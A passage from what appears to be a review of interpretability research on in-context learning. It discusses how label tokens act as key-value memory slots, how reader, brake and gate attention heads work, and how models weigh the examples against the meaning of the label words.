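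Patching gives better evidence about where the examples take effect. Liu took the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia 1B from a prompt with balanced labels and copied them into the prompt with identical ones. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for balanced labels. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{0.431 - 0.048}{0.443 - 0.048} \approx 0.97,$$

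close to the 98.4 per cent that Liu reports. In Llama, patching five layers recovered 89 per cent.

The copied activations came from a prompt in which "dog" was one of the labels, so they could equally have supplied the missing word or removed an override. In Pythia, patching four of the 128 heads recovered 88 per cent of the gap. But ablating the heads that promoted "cat" most strongly did not restore "dog", and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels, so those heads seem to promote labels in general.

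Liu argues that no Bayesian process would compute the right answer and then discard it. If Tao and colleagues are right, the model doesn't have to discard anything. It may represent the animal correctly and then search for a word among the labels in the examples, which don't include "dog".

### Label tokens as a memory

To search for a word, the model must have stored which label went with which kind of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Words are Anchors* that, in the early layers, information from the text before each label in the examples collects at that label. In later layers, the model uses this information at the end of the prompt to predict the answer.

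The study used GPT2-XL and GPT-J with one demonstration per class. When the researchers stopped the label tokens from attending to earlier words in the first five layers, the models' answers changed a lot. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random non-label words, had little effect. In the later layers, the attention from the end of the prompt to each label also predicted the model's answer, with an area under the ROC curve approaching 0.8. These tests measured agreement with the model's own answers, so they show where information travels but not whether the examples improved discrimination.

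In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) worked out in much more detail what the label tokens hold. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts of up to twelve short sentences in two classes, such as animals and food. Most of the labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar".

They describe each label token as a slot in a memory, with the class of the preceding sentence as its key and the label itself as its value. If a sentence about animals is labelled "foo", the key is "animals" and the value is "foo". A new sentence about animals matches that key, and the model copies out "foo".

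To separate keys from values, Gao and Gao changed one thing in a prompt and patched the activations at the label tokens. They measured the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B. Its last two columns cover the eight heads that matched classes most sharply.

| Change to the prompt | Total change in margin | Through keys | Through values |
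|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels affected the margin through the values, while changing a sentence's class affected it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another from the same class moved the margin by only 0.08, so the model seems to use little about the sentence besides its class. Patching all the heads in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 points in the second row. The paper's text attributes this effect to the keys alone, but its results table lists keys and values together, so the smaller test on eight heads is better evidence for the role of the keys.

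### Writing, reading and damping

About twenty heads in the middle layers of Qwen write the class of each sentence into the label token after it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the end of the prompt to the slots whose class matches and copy their labels. Ablating twenty of the readers lowered the margin by 0.74, but ablating any single one changed it by at most 0.09.

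A third group, the brakes, pushes against the label that appeared most recently. Ablating 24 brakes nearly tripled the margin but left the model favouring whichever label came last. Readers give more attention to recent slots, and the brakes partly compensate. Incomplete compensation could explain part of the recency bias that behavioural studies found.

Gao and Gao measured how much of the effect passes through the readers by changing the class of one example sentence and patching in only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt. With rare words as labels, this moved Qwen's margin by 1.08 points, 60 per cent of the 1.80 points produced by the whole change. With symbols as labels, the share was 57 per cent. The readers accounted for the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama 3.2 3B.

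The readers don't always read. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful still has to attend to something, and these heads fall back on the first token of the prompt. If $n$ of $N$ slots match, the attention on the matching slots is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{S}},$$

where $L$ is the match score of a matching slot, $S$ is the score of the first token, and $r$ covers the rest of the prompt. Non-matching slots have a score of 0.

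When a label appears more than once, a signal at the end of the prompt, which Gao and Gao call a gate, lowers $S$ relative to $L$. Adding the gate to prompts without repeated labels lowered $S$ by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. If $N = 4$, $n = 2$, $e^L = 4$, $r = 2$ and $e^S = 16$, the matching slots get 8/28, or 29 per cent, of the attention. Lowering $S$ by 1.75 reduces $e^S$ to about 2.8 and raises their share to 54 per cent.

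The gate may explain why one example per class is often too few for arbitrary labels. The model found the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class and 96 per cent of the time with six. When no label repeated, Qwen gave one of the labels on only 10 per cent of prompts. Llama did so on 67 per cent, so its gate is much weaker.

Gao and Gao also trained small models from scratch. These models learned to read the slots but developed a gate only when the training data penalised them for using labels that had appeared once. In ordinary text, a word that appears once after an arrow is probably a poor predictor of what follows the next arrow.

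The formula, with values fitted to twelve examples, worked fairly well for prompts with one slot per class but failed for prompts with eighteen examples. One strong reader gave 18 per cent of its attention to the matching slots when there were six and 19 per cent when there were nine. Additional examples mostly divided the same attention among more slots.

The circuit also suggests a limit to what models can learn from examples. The models never learned some tasks, such as labelling words by their third letter or by whether they had an even number of letters, and Gao and Gao found no simple internal representation of these classes. When they manually wrote a usable class signal into the slots and the end of the prompt, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The examples in this setting seem to link labels to distinctions the model can already make rather than create new ones.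 Gao and Gao call the evidence correlational, and their tests are too narrow to rule out that examples could do more in longer prompts or larger models.

### Ordinary label words

With ordinary labels such as "animal" and "food", the meaning of the words also affects the answer. Gao and Gao separated this from the effect of the examples by running each prompt with normal labels and with flipped ones. They scored both against the label that the examples supported. If $M_n$ and $M_f$ are the two margins, then

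$$R = \frac{M_n + M_f}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_n - M_f}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows word meaning. For Qwen3 4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35, which gives $R \approx 2.87$ and $P \approx 2.52$.

The part that follows word meaning lies largely outside the circuit. Removing the MLPs that Gao and Gao left out of the circuit lowered the margin by 3.8 with ordinary labels but only 1.1 with symbols. Removing late heads outside the circuit increased $P$ by about 2, so those heads had been reducing the effect of word meaning.

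The heads found with arbitrary labels were also not enough for the part that follows the examples. Keeping only those heads at the end of the prompt preserved between a quarter and a half of $R$. Gao and Gao then added 110 heads that mattered for ordinary labels in Qwen, for a total of 189 of 1,152, and this preserved nearly all of $R$. The same kinds of heads are involved with "foo" and with "animal", but there are far more of them with "animal". Experiments with arbitrary labels may therefore miss much of what happens in an ordinary prompt.

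The same measurements help to explain the behaviour of larger models when labels are flipped:

| Qwen3 base model | Follows examples ($R$) | Follows word meaning ($P$) | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Models of every size had readers, brakes and a gate. Both parts became stronger as the models grew, but $R$ grew faster. At least in this family, the ability to follow flipped labels therefore seems to come from a gradual shift in the balance between them, not from a new component in large models. In the smallest model the two parts cancelled out, which would look like guessing if only accuracy were measured.

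In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, $R$ was 7.30 and $P$ was 6.75. Both had grown about two and a half times, and their ratio had barely changed. This doesn't fit Jerry Wei and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning strengthens the use of word meanings more than learning from examples, but it comes from a single model.

### What each division separates

An entailment prompt that uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false shows how these studies divide the task differently. Yang and colleagues use "recognition" for knowing that the answer must be "cat" or "dog", and "learning" for picking "cat". Tao and colleagues use "inference" for deciding that the first sentence implies the second, and "verbalization" for everything needed to express that decision as "cat". This includes the pairing of "cat" with true, which Yang and colleagues would count as learning. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the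 pairing is the link between a slot's key and its value.

None of these experiments isolates output format as Long and colleagues define it, where the model gives a permitted class in words the parser doesn't recognise. The next table shows what would happen in each experiment if a model answered "favourable" when the label was "positive".

| Study | What it separates | Treatment of "favourable" |
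|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | label words from other words; right label from wrong | a failure of recognition, like "neutral" |
| Tao and colleagues | inferred answer from the word for it | an unexpected word, outside the flip rate |
| Wang and colleagues | gathering information at labels from drawing on it | a change in the predicted words, with no separate category |
| Gao and Gao | class from label; examples from word meaning | invisible, because the margin compares only the labels |

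Yang and colleagues intend the recognition score to cover words related to the labels. Ablating the heads they found with "positive" and "negative" also did damage when the labels were "favourable" and "unfavourable". These heads may therefore promote a wrongly worded answer along with the expected one. But the researchers' measure after ablation accepts only the exact labels, so it can't distinguish a loss of the label space from a change of wording.

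Liu's experiment with two-word labels comes closest to isolating format. When the examples were labeled "very positive" or "very negative", the probability that three base models began their answer with "very" rose from below 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98. This probability was about as high whether the examples were all positive, all negative or balanced. The class of the labels mainly affected the next word. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 when all the examples were positive and 0.05 to 0.17 when all were negative. Wording and choice of class can evidently vary independently in the output, but Liu did not look for the parts of the network responsible for each.

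To find them, researchers could patch activations between prompts with the same texts and classes but different label wordings, such as "positive" and "very positive". They would also have to read the whole reply. These studies mostly examine the next token or the probabilities of known labels, but the format errors that Long and colleagues counted include explanations and phrases that appear only as the model continues writing.
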